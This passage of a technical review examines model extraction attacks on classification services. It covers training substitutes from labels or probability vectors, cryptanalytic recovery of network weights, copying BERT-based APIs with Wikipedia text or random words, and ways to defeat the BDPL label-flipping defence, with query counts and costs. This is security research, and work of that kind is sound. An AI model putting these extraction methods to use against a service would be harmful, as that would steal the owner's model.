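| Negative | 0.0159 | 0.3 | +0.2841 | +0.3 |

Both attackers raise the logit for positive and lower the one for negative. But the label-only attacker also lowers the logit for neutral, although the substitute's probability for that class is already too low. The label changes every logit, but it identifies only the top class. Every other class gets a target of zero, regardless of the probability the model gave it. With 10 classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits, while the vector contains nine independent numbers.

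Pal and colleagues measured the difference with ActiveThief, the attack that uses a substitute to choose which public photographs to send. They gave the same explanation for the improvement, that the substitute receives a signal for every output on every query. The table shows percentages of agreement, and the last two columns show what label-only attackers achieved with larger budgets:

| Target's task | Labels, 10,000 queries | Probabilities, 10,000 queries | Labels, 30,000 queries (best rule) | Labels, 120,000 queries |
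|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.80 | 98.61 | 98.18 | 98.54 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.20 | 77.29 | 78.36 | 84.99 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 72.71 | 86.90 | 86.71 | 93.68 |

With 10,000 queries, the probabilities added 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on road signs. The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain gains this large, since the five selection rules differed by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10 at that budget. On MNIST the gain was under 3 points, but it removed two thirds of the remaining disagreement. The comparison covers only images, so it does not show how much probabilities help an attacker copy a text classifier.

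### When labels are almost as useful

An attacker who receives only labels can make up for the missing probabilities by sending more queries. On CIFAR-10 and road signs, 30,000 labels were about as useful as 10,000 probability vectors, and the additional 20,000 queries would cost $10 at the 2016 price. Correia-Silva and colleagues used only labels to make the successful copies described in the previous section. Hiding the probabilities is therefore most useful when something other than price, such as a strict daily allowance, limits the number of queries.

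The probabilities also matter less when the target is very confident. If it returns (0.9990, 0.0009, 0.0001), the gradient is almost the same as for the label, because every entry is within 0.001 of 1 or 0. An attacker can magnify the small entries by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. With T = 3, the vector becomes (0.875, 0.084, 0.041), which makes it clear that the second class is more plausible than the third. Jagielski and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 in one of their attacks. Rounding to two decimals would prevent this, because the original vector becomes (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) and changing the temperature can't restore the lost digits.

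A third factor is how much the substitute has learned before it is trained on the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker all of the target's training images for CIFAR-10, but not their labels. The attacker used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabeled images, and reached 88.79% agreement with the target after 250 queries, compared with 53.61% for ordinary training. A substitute that can already group similar images mainly has to learn which class each group belongs to, and labels are enough for that. The same should hold for a substitute that starts from a strong pretrained network. But Jagielski and colleagues did not compare labels with probabilities in this experiment, so it is uncertain how much prior learning reduces the advantage of probabilities.

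Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker with plenty of suitable images doesn't need much of the vector. The target was a classifier with 1,000 classes, trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker queried it with images from ImageNet and trained substitutes on either all 1,000 probabilities or only the top five. Agreement with the target, measured on the five most probable classes, differed by less than 0.4 points, and was slightly higher with the top five probabilities in three of the four comparisons. Training the larger substitute on ImageNet's own labels instead of the target's answers lowered agreement by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. The target's top-1 labels would probably work at least as well as ImageNet's, since they include some of the target's mistakes.

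### The limits of training a copy

Even training on the whole vector rarely produces an exact copy. The result depends on the random initial weights and the order of the training data, and the attacker cannot know which ones the target's owner used. In the clothing experiment from the first section, Jagielski and colleagues matched both and still got only 93.7% agreement on ordinary test images, because small differences in graphics processors' calculations also affect training. When both differed, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary images and 67.1% on adversarial images. The highest achievable agreement depends on the task, since their substitutes for a house-number classifier reached 97.61%.

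This ceiling on agreement doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants an accurate model. In the Instagram experiment, the best substitute trained on a tenth of ImageNet was 64.5% accurate with the target's answers and 62.5% with ImageNet's own labels. The target's answers therefore improved accuracy even though the substitute didn't closely agree with the target.

### Recovering the weights of a network

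Jagielski and colleagues also found a way to calculate the weights of a small network without training. It works on networks made of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3) and contributes to a logit with a weight of 5. When 2x₁ − x₂ is below 3, the unit has no effect on the logit. When it is above 3, raising x₁ by one adds an extra 10 to the logit, and raising x₂ by one subtracts an extra 5.

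The attacker moves along a line through the input space and looks for points where the slope of the output suddenly changes. At this unit's switching point, the slope changes by 10 in the x₁ direction and by −5 in the x₂ direction, so the unit's two weights must be in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker doesn't need their overall scale, because other weights can compensate for it, but does need their sign. The change in slope does not reveal the sign, because a unit computing max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 3) would produce the same change. The attacker therefore needs further queries to find out on which side the unit is active. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can find the second by solving linear equations.

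On MNIST classifiers with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, they disagreed on two. The attack took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. It needs logits at full 64-bit precision. Sufficiently precise probabilities would also work, because the log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits. According to Jagielski and colleagues, altering the probabilities, leaving out some classes or returning only labels would each stop this attack.

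Cryptographers then took up the problem, because a network resembles a cipher in which known operations alternate with secret ones. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. By 2024, researchers with access to logits could recover the weights of deeper networks without trying every combination of signs. The first label-only method, from the same year, worked only on networks with up to four units in their hidden layers.

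Carlini and colleagues extended label-only recovery to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. An attacker who sees only labels cannot observe the slope of the output, but can locate the decision boundary. The boundary is flat except where a unit switches on or off, where it usually bends. The attacker follows the boundary from bend to bend, works out which bends belong to the same unit, and calculates that unit's weights from their positions. To find the sign of those weights, the attacker walks away from a bend in both directions. The next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner on the side where the unit is active, so the attacker repeats the test from many starting points and takes the majority result.

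The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network, but the experiment was not a complete attack on a live service. Carlini and colleagues assumed that they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and their timings left out the weeks that grouping the bends would have taken. They also calculated the direction of the boundary from the target's parameters, which a real attacker could not see.

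Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that a unit that is always active never creates a bend, so the attacker cannot recover its weights by looking for one. Ignoring the unit introduces errors that stop the attack. In deeper networks, some units switch so rarely that finding a bend would take exponentially many queries. Ito and colleagues therefore recover such units from their effect on the next layer.

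Two papers from 2026 make label-only recovery more practical. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the attack by several orders of magnitude, mainly by grouping the bends more efficiently, and extends it to LeNet-5, a small image network. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) find the signs without extra queries and report the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks of this kind. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies agreed with them on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker must know the network's architecture and be able to send any input, and the target must compute with high precision. Commercial image classifiers are far larger, so for now training a substitute is a much greater threat to them than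 these attacks.

Even a perfect label-only attack would not recover the probabilities, for the same reason as in the loan example. Doubling all the logits for the product review would leave its label positive but raise that label's probability from 0.87 to 0.98. Ito and colleagues therefore judge their copies by whether the labels match the original model's.

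## Is copying with natural data a greater threat to image models or to text models?

Pal and colleagues tested ActiveThief, an attack that chooses which public images or sentences to send, on both image and text models. In their preprint, they report that copies trained with public data agreed with the original model more often than copies trained with random noise, by an average factor of 4.70 for images and 2.11 for text. These factors mostly reflect how well the noise worked, so they don't show that image models are about twice as exposed.

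Each factor is the agreement from 30,000 public inputs divided by the agreement from 100,000 noise inputs. A program that always gives the same answer agrees with a two-class target about half the time, so agreement from noise starts much higher on two-class tasks. On IMDB, where the target classifies film reviews as positive or negative, agreement from noise reached 53.23%, so even a perfect copy would have had a factor of only 1.88. On CIFAR-10, where it reached 10.62%, a perfect copy would have had a factor of 9.42. Perfect copies of all four text classifiers in the preprint would have averaged 2.66, far below the 4.70 that imperfect image copies achieved. The text average depends heavily on one task, sorting questions into six types, which had a factor of 3.32. Without it, the average is 1.71.

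### Correcting for chance

A fairer measure is how much of the possible agreement above chance the substitute achieved. With K equally common classes, guessing gives an agreement of 1/K, so an agreement of A can be rescaled as

(A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The rescaled agreement score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect copy. For CIFAR-10 it is (78.36 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 76%. For MR, a two-class set of sentences from film reviews, it is (83.96 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 68%. The table shows percentage agreement for label-only attacks, using the best selection rule for each task. The last column is calculated from Pal and colleagues' figures and is not a result they published.

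| Target's task | Classes | 100,000 noise inputs | 30,000 public inputs | Public inputs, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 20.56 | 98.18 | 98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 10.62 | 78.36 | 76 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 45.53 | 86.71 | 86 |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 2 | 75.79 | 83.96 | 68 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 53.23 | 82.90 | 66 |
| News topics (AG News) | 5 | 35.50 | 87.04 | 84 |

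Rescaling widens the gap between the averages for images and text from 3 points to 14, so images look more exposed in these experiments. But the news classifier was easier to copy than the CIFAR-10 one, and MNIST, an easy task, raises the image average a lot. The MR test set has only 1,066 sentences, so sampling error alone could move the agreement measured on it by about 2 points either way, or 4 after rescaling.

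The supplement by Pal and colleagues lists five classes for AG News, although the standard version of the dataset has four. Using four classes would change the rescaled figure only from 84% to 83%.

### Other differences between the two experiments

The image and text experiments also differed in their models and training. Pal and colleagues' image classifiers had twelve convolutional layers, while their main text classifier had only one, on top of a layer of word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The text targets used embeddings already trained on a large body of text, but the substitutes had to learn theirs from scratch during the attack. In the image experiments, both targets and substitutes learned everything from scratch, so the attacker did not have this disadvantage.

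The public text may also have been a poorer match for the task. IMDB reviews average 237 words, while the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences, which are typically much shorter. The text attacker had fewer selection rules to choose from.

Switching from convolutional text networks to recurrent ones, which read a text one word at a time, would alone remove much of the gap. When the attacker used all 89,000 Wikipedia sentences, agreement on IMDB was 86.38% when the original model and the copy were both convolutional and 90.22% when both were recurrent. After rescaling, these figures are 73% and 80%. The comparable figures for CIFAR-10 are 80% with 100,000 photographs and 83% with 120,000.

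All of these results come from attacks that used only the predicted labels. Pal and colleagues tested attacks that used probabilities on image models only, so ActiveThief cannot show whether image or text models are more exposed to an attack that uses the full probability vector.

### Copying BERT with Wikipedia text and random words

The networks in ActiveThief are small and start with little or no prior training. Developers now usually take a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, made this approach standard for text. Because BERT is public, an attacker can start from the same model that the target's owner used.

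Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Their attacker, which had no data from the task, queried the target with either Wikipedia passages or random sequences of words, then fine-tuned BERT on the answers. One target, trained on the SST2 dataset, judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. Another, trained on MNLI, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A third, trained on BoolQ, answered yes-or-no questions about a passage.

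Unrelated pairs of texts would teach a substitute little about such comparisons. For MNLI, the attacker therefore made the second sentence by replacing three words in the first. For questions, the attacker took random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. The table shows percentages of agreement, with costs based on Google's prices at the time:

| Target's task | Queries | Cost | Wikipedia, probabilities | Wikipedia, labels | Random words, probabilities |
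|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 67,349 | $62 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 72.5 | 73.0 | training failed |

Random words did almost as well as Wikipedia on the first two tasks, whereas random pixels had failed completely on CIFAR-10. This is probably because a random string of words still contains meaningful parts, while random pixels contain nothing comparable. For example, the word "dreadful" indicates sentiment even if the rest of the sentence is nonsense, and BERT already represents the word's meaning. This may also be why noise reached 75.79% on MR, although it does not explain why noise did so badly on IMDB.

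Natural text helps more when queries are scarce. On SST2, with a tenth of the budget (about 6,700 queries), the substitute was 89.6% accurate using Wikipedia text and 75.9% accurate using random words. The target was 93.1% accurate. Random words are also easier to detect. A classifier that Krishna and colleagues trained to separate real queries from fake ones was at least 99.1% accurate on them.

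SST2 takes its sentences from the same collection of film reviews as MR, which allows a rough comparison with ActiveThief. With labels only, ActiveThief reached 86.21% agreement on MR using 89,000 sentences, while the BERT substitute reached 94.2% on SST2 using 67,349. Part of the improvement probably comes from the BERT target being more accurate, since two accurate models can disagree on fewer inputs. Even so, changing the model raised agreement by 8 points on nearly the same task, more than twice the gap between ActiveThief's image and text averages.

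Hiding the probabilities lowered agreement by at most 1.3 points, and on BoolQ the label-only substitute did slightly better. Krishna and colleagues conclude that returning only labels is not a viable defence. But they tested only tasks with two or three classes. With two classes, the probability vector contains one independent number, so there is little to hide. The result may not apply to a text classifier with hundreds of categories.

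These substitutes copy the target's behaviour on ordinary text much better than on strange text. Krishna and colleagues also copied a model trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out words from a passage. They compared the two models' answers using F1, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap. The Wikipedia-trained substitute's answers matched the target's with an F1 of 86.6 on real questions, but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on.

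The target's answers to nonsense seem to be partly accidental. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random starting points. The five versions' answers matched with an F1 of 90.4 on real questions, but only 53.0 on Wikipedia-based nonsense and 41.2 on random words. Substitutes learned more from nonsense questions on which the five versions agreed. An extracted BERT model would therefore be more useful to a competitor who wants accurate answers than to an attacker who needs to predict how the target reacts to unusual inputs.

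### How much pretraining helps the attacker

Krishna and colleagues tested how much the attack depended on BERT by repeating it with QANet, a question-answering network with no pretraining beyond its word embeddings. QANet learned well from the target's answers to real questions, reaching an F1 of 79.5, but with Wikipedia-based questions its F1 fell more than 20 points, to 58.9. A substitute that started from BERT, also trained without real questions, scored only 4.5 points below the original model.

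Ready-made embeddings alone raised QANet's score from 54.0 to 58.9 with Wikipedia-based questions and from 43.2 to 55.9 with random words. The text substitutes in ActiveThief had no ready-made embeddings, so its results probably understate the threat to text models.

An attacker does not need to know which pretrained model the owner used. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, when the target was the larger version of BERT, a substitute based on the same version was 77.8% accurate on MNLI, against 72.5% for one based on the smaller version. But when the target was the smaller version, the larger one still made a more accurate substitute, at 76.3% against 75.7%. XLNet, a stronger language model, also copied the SQuAD target better than BERT did, with an F1 of 89.2 against 86.1. These results suggest that the quality of the attacker's pretrained model matters more than an exact match with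 the target's. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, argue that extraction gets easier as commercial models adopt the same transformer architecture.

The evidence for images is less consistent. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues used pretrained substitutes to copy both pretrained classifiers and small networks trained from scratch. For road signs, the copy of the pretrained classifier was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for its target, but the copy of the small network was only 54.5% accurate, compared with 91.5%. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the pretrained classifier reached 88.2%, compared with 94.6% for its target, and the copy of the small network reached 61.4%, compared with 84.5%.

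*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports the opposite result. Pretrained substitutes scored highly even against a target that had a different architecture and had been trained from scratch. In the same experiments, substitutes without pretraining learned better from targets without pretraining, so an attacker does best to train the way the owner did. The two studies may disagree because they used different targets. Until somebody explains the disagreement, an owner should not count on training from scratch as a defence.

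Pretraining also makes it hard to compare results between papers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out that papers often don't report whether the substitute was pretrained, and that public pretrained models are more available for some kinds of data than others. It recommends treating their availability as part of the attacker's strength. Such models are easy to find for everyday photographs or English text but might not exist for an unusual type of sensor data.

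### When public photographs are not enough

Atli and colleagues studied when Knockoff Nets, the attack that trains a copy on the target's probability vectors for public photographs, fails. They sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five pretrained classifiers. The attack worked well on four of them but much less well on the fifth, which graded diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, which few public photographs resemble. The copy of that classifier was 53.5% accurate, compared with 71.1% for the target.

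The choice of photographs can matter even for everyday objects. The CIFAR-10 target labeled few ImageNet pictures "deer" or "horse", and the copy was 79% accurate on horses, compared with 96% for the target. When Atli and colleagues instead sent retina scans to the other four classifiers, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. A large collection of similar images is therefore a poor substitute for the varied images an attacker needs.

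Hiding the probabilities did far more damage here than it did in the BERT experiments. The table shows the accuracy of the copies:

| Target's task | Classes | Full probability vector | Top-1 label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
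| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of classes, since a single label reveals less of the model's full output when there are many classes. This fits the results for birds and everyday objects, but road signs lost less than a point with 43 classes, while CIFAR-10 lost 17.5 with ten. Four of the five full-vector copies were weaker than in the main experiment, where the bird copy reached 70.9% and the CIFAR-10 copy 88.2%, so the differences within each row are more informative than the absolute levels. Correia-Silva and colleagues made good copies from labels alone using 3.4 million photographs, so more queries might recover some of the loss.

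Atli and colleagues do not conclude that image models are safe, because a realistic attacker could collect unlabelled images of the right kind.

### Comparing pretrained models

The main experiments by Atli and Krishna and their colleagues have similar designs. In both, the target and the substitute start from pretrained models, the attacker sends public data without choosing it actively, and the service returns the full probability vector. The last column below shows how much of the target's accuracy above chance the copy kept, again calculated from the published figures:

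| Target's task | Classes | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 100,000 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| Road signs | 43 | 100,000 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| Small photographs | 10 | 100,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 92% |
| Bird species | 200 | 100,000 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 100,000 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 66% |
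| Sentiment | 2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 96% |
| Comparing sentences | 3 | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 85% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 2 | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 64% |
| Yes-or-no questions, more queries | 2 | 471,350 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 87% |

The ranges are almost identical, from 66% to 97% for images and from 64% to 96% for text, and tasks within each domain differ far more than the two domains do. The low figure for yes-or-no questions is partly due to the small query budget. Even so, it overstates how much the copy learned, because a program that always gave the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time.

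In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) tried one label-only attack on both kinds of model, and text models appeared more vulnerable. With 1,070 queries, their copy of a BERT news classifier was 87.01% accurate, compared with 98.65% for the target. With 8,429 ImageNet photographs, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was only 56.11% accurate, compared with 91.82% for the target. But they queried the news classifier with other news articles, while for the CIFAR-10 classifier they used general photographs and a substitute with a different architecture. When they copied a classifier of handwritten digits using handwritten letters, the copy was 86.83% accurate and the target 94.83%, close to the result for news.

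Neither image models nor text models are consistently more vulnerable in these comparisons. ActiveThief's advantage for images holds for its own small networks and labels, but it disappears in the experiments with pretrained models. The risk to a service depends more on whether the attacker can find inputs that resemble the task and a good pretrained model to start from. A service that judges the sentiment of English reviews is an easy target on both counts, and one that grades retina scans is harder. Returning only labels would do little to protect the sentiment service, but it could seriously hinder someone copying a classifier of 200 bird species on a limited budget.

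## What does differential privacy on the predicted label promise?

A service that returns only labels still gives the true label for every query, and label-only attacks depend on that. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes a boundary differentially private layer between the model and the customer, which randomly flips the labels of inputs close to the decision boundary. Many attacks concentrate their queries there, while Zheng and colleagues expect most honest queries to fall further away and get true labels. They claim that an attacker cannot locate the boundary beyond a set precision, however many queries they send. The 2023 survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* repeats the claim as a guarantee.

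### Finding inputs near the boundary

The owner first chooses a width Δ. The boundary-sensitive zone contains every input closer than Δ to the decision boundary of the model f:

Z_Δ = {x : dist(x, f) < Δ}

A neural network has no simple formula for its boundary, so the layer cannot calculate this distance directly. Instead, it moves one feature of the input at a time, up by Δ and down by Δ, and runs the model on each result. An input with d features has 2d of these "corner points". If the model gives any of them a different label from the original, the layer treats the input as sensitive.

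In the loan model from the section on probability vectors, the label for a borrower with an income of $10,000 changes from "will repay" to "will default" at a debt of $18,750. If Δ is $1,250 and a customer asks about this borrower with a debt of $17,750, the layer tests debts of $16,500 and $19,000, and incomes of $8,750 and $11,250. Only the debt of $19,000 changes the label, but one change is enough.

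Zheng and colleagues prove that the test is exact if distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the features and the boundary is flat nearby. With ordinary straight-line distance, the test can miss inputs, because the shortest route to the boundary may change many features slightly. In a linear model with equal weights on all d features, moving one feature by Δ changes the score only as much as a straight-line move of Δ/√d in the direction that changes the score fastest. For a 784-pixel image, the test would then find a zone 28 times thinner than the owner intended.

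The test also needs up to 226 extra runs of the model for an input with 113 features, and up to 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The layer can stop as soon as one label changes, so inputs far from the boundary, which include most honest queries, take the longest to check.

### How the layer flips labels

For a sensitive input, the layer uses boundary randomised response, a version of the coin-flipping survey method from the first section. It returns the true label with probability

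p = 1/2 + √(exp(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2 exp(ε))

and the other label otherwise. At ε = 0.01, p is about 0.535, so the layer flips almost half of the sensitive labels. At ε = 0.64, p is about 0.778.

The formula follows from the definition of ε-boundary differential privacy, which concerns pairs of queries. Let y₁ and y₂ be the true labels of two inputs in the zone, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the labels that the layer returns. The definition requires that

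exp(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ exp(ε)

An attacker who sees both answers should therefore remain unsure whether the two inputs are on the same side of the boundary. Suppose the two answers match. If the true labels also match, the layer either kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If the true labels differ, the layer flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the first probability to the second equal to exp(ε) and solving for p gives the formula. At ε = 0.01, two matching answers leave the attacker only 50.25% sure that the true labels match.

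This calculation assumes that the attacker initially considers two inputs equally likely to have the same label or different labels. But two inputs that differ only in the tenth decimal place almost certainly have the same label, and no amount of noise in the answers can hide this from the attacker.

The guarantee for a single answer is also weaker than the same ε would give under ordinary differential privacy. At ε = 0.01, an answer is 1.15 times as likely to be true as false, which corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 0.14 for that query's label. For small ε, the probability of a true answer exceeds one half by about √(ε/8), so making ε 100 times smaller reduces this margin only tenfold.

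The layer also stores its answer to each sensitive input, flipped or not, and returns that answer if a customer sends exactly the same input again. Without this cache, an attacker could repeat one query many times and take the majority answer.

### Results on mushrooms and incomes

Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on two standard datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 records with 113 features, and the model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous. Adult has 48,842 census records with 109 features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they protected a logistic regression model and a neural network with 20 hidden units.

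The attacker knew the type of model and its training settings, and used line search, which looks for the boundary between two inputs with different labels. Zheng and colleagues scaled every feature to between −1 and 1 and set Δ to 1/8, a sixteenth of a feature's range, and ε to 0.01. They measured how often the copy and the target agreed on sensitive inputs, which they called the "extraction rate". After about 5,000 queries, BDPL lowered agreement by up to 12 percentage points.

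Utility is the share of answers that the layer left unflipped. It settled above 80% in every setting except logistic regression on Adult, one of the four tested. Even at 80%, the flipped answers make the service substantially worse for customers. The layer flips 46.5% of sensitive labels at this ε, so a utility of 80% means that about 43% of the queries were in the zone. The assumption that honest customers mostly ask about inputs far from the boundary does not hold very well at this zone width.

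A narrower zone means fewer flipped labels but less protection. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered agreement by up to 12 points for logistic regression and up to 10 for the neural networks. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 had much less effect, lowering agreement by at most 4 points, even though the layer flipped 46.5% of sensitive labels instead of 22%. The attacker's training apparently averaged out much of the extra noise.

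Zheng and colleagues also compared BDPL with flipping labels at random for all inputs. Using logistic regression on Mushrooms, they raised the rate of random flips until both defences gave the same overall agreement. On sensitive inputs, agreement was 5 to 7 points lower with BDPL, which they say raised the copy's error rate there by 30% to 50%. Placing the noise near the boundary therefore concentrates the copy's errors there, which could help against an attacker preparing inputs to evade a spam filter. Because they matched the defences on agreement rather than on the number of flipped labels, the comparison does not establish which one gives honest customers better service.

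### Extending the layer to several classes

*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) extended BDPL to models with more than two classes. For each sensitive input, the new version picks a "counter class", the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. It does this by majority vote among the corner points whose labels differ from the original, and samples only some of the features to save time. It then returns either the true class or the counter class, with the same probabilities as before. For example, if a review is close to the boundary between positive and neutral, the customer gets one of those two labels and never "negative".

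The guarantee applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes. Zheng and colleagues tested it on models that predicted happiness from the American General Social Survey (16,127 records) and race from Adult. With the same Δ and ε as before, agreement fell by about 5 or 6 points for the multi-class neural networks. They note that considering only one counter class may concentrate the noise on particular pairs of classes.

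They also proposed a version without a fixed zone, in which the noise fades with distance from the boundary. It uses the same formula for p but replaces ε with

ε × dist(x, f) / Δ

With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, the setting chosen to keep utility above 80%, an input at a distance of 1/8 gets its true label 64% of the time. At a distance of 1, which is half of a feature's range, the figure is only 88%. For logistic regression, this version lowered agreement by up to 4 points more than the original, but it gives some wrong answers even to customers whose inputs are far from any boundary. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered agreement by up to 25 points, while utility fell by 35 points.

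In the tests most relevant to image services, Zheng and colleagues used BDPL, with Δ = 1/7 and ε = 0.01, to protect classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs against ActiveThief. When the attacker chose photographs at random, BDPL lowered agreement by only 1.5 points on each task. With ActiveThief's combined rule, which favours images near the substitute's boundary, the reduction was 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Utility stayed above 90%.

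These effects are small compared with the 13 points Pal and colleagues gained against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier by tripling the number of random photographs. Zheng and colleagues explain that few natural photographs fall near the boundary and the corner-point test may be unreliable for inputs with thousands of features. They suggest running the test on a smaller internal layer of the network instead.

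### Averaging the answers

The definition limits what two answers reveal about whether two labels match, but not what 1,000 answers reveal together. Each answer is also still slightly more likely to be true than false. The claim that the boundary stays hidden however many queries an attacker sends therefore does not follow from the definition.

Suppose an attacker picks an input in the zone and makes many copies of it, each with a different tiny change. The copies are almost certainly all on the same side of the boundary, but they are not identical, so the cache does not recognise them and the layer flips a new coin for each. With N answers, the share that is true has a standard error of about 0.5/√N. To separate 0.535 from 0.5 by two standard errors, the attacker needs

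N ≈ (2 × 0.5 / 0.0354)² ≈ 800

On average, 428 of the 800 answers would then be true and 372 false, and the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Higher values of ε make this much cheaper:

| ε | Probability that a sensitive answer is true | Answers needed to find the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.535 | 800 |
| 0.16 | 0.641 | 50 |
| 0.64 | 0.778 | 13 |
| 1.00 | 0.840 | 9 |

Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attack on logistic regression used 827 queries. Replacing each query with 800 near-copies would take about 660,000 queries and cost $330 at the 2016 price. At ε = 0.64, the attack would take about 11,000 queries and cost around $5. Both estimates are probably too high, because queries outside the zone don't need to be repeated.

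The owner could round inputs before checking the cache, so that near-copies all get the same stored answer. But the attacker can get a similar effect without near-copies by fitting a model to the answers for many different inputs, because those answers all help to determine the same parameters and the random flips tend to cancel out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that flipping labels with a constant probability does not work as a defence because algorithms can learn from noisy answers. BDPL also flips labels with a constant probability, though only within the zone.

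### Finding the middle of the zone

An attacker could locate some boundaries even if the layer flipped sensitive labels with a probability of exactly one half. In the loan example, the zone for an income of $10,000 runs from a debt of $17,500 to one of $20,000. The answer is always "will repay" below the zone and always "will default" above it. An attacker who asks about debts $10 apart would see the answers become mixed near $17,500 and consistent again near $20,000. The boundary is halfway between those debts, at $18,750.

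The cache does not prevent this, because every query is different. The method works best on a flat boundary with a zone of equal width on both sides, so it would be harder to use on a deep network or if the owner made the zone lopsided.

A synthetic experiment in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) illustrates the weakness of symmetric noise. Xian, Hong and Ding disturbed the output of a linear model with a sine wave, which produced errors evenly on both sides of the decision boundary. The service's answers matched the original model's labels 86% of the time, while the attacker's copy matched them 92% of the time, so the defence harmed customers more than the attacker.

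### How close can the copy get?

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement levelled off as the attacker sent more queries, usually before 5,000 and in the worst cases at 15,000 or 20,000. They take this as evidence that BDPL puts a theoretical upper limit on extraction. But the experiments stopped at 20,000 queries, so a curve that flattened only near the end could easily rise again. A plateau may also reflect the limits of the attack, such as how closely its line search approaches the boundary, rather than a limit on the information in the answers.

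The level of the plateau also counts against the claim. If the answers revealed nothing about where the boundary runs within the zone, a guess would match the target on about half of the sensitive inputs. The error rates from the comparison with random flipping imply that the copy matched the target on roughly 70% to 85% of them. The layer's own answers matched on only 53.5%, so the copy predicted the target's labels near the boundary better than the protected service did.

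*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) criticises BDPL because extraction can approach 90% when the attacker sends many queries, and because Zheng and colleagues do not explain how to choose ε. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* and attribute the 90% figure to BDPL's own experiments, so it is a reading of the published curves rather than the result of a stronger attack.

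An example from the 2022 extension fits this reading. In one setting with no defence in place, an attacker used 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90% to 97%. BDPL cancelled that gain while flipping 11% of the answers. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because the last few points take the most queries to gain. That may be true against an attacker who needs a near-perfect copy, but a competitor who wants a cheaper service might be satisfied with 90%.

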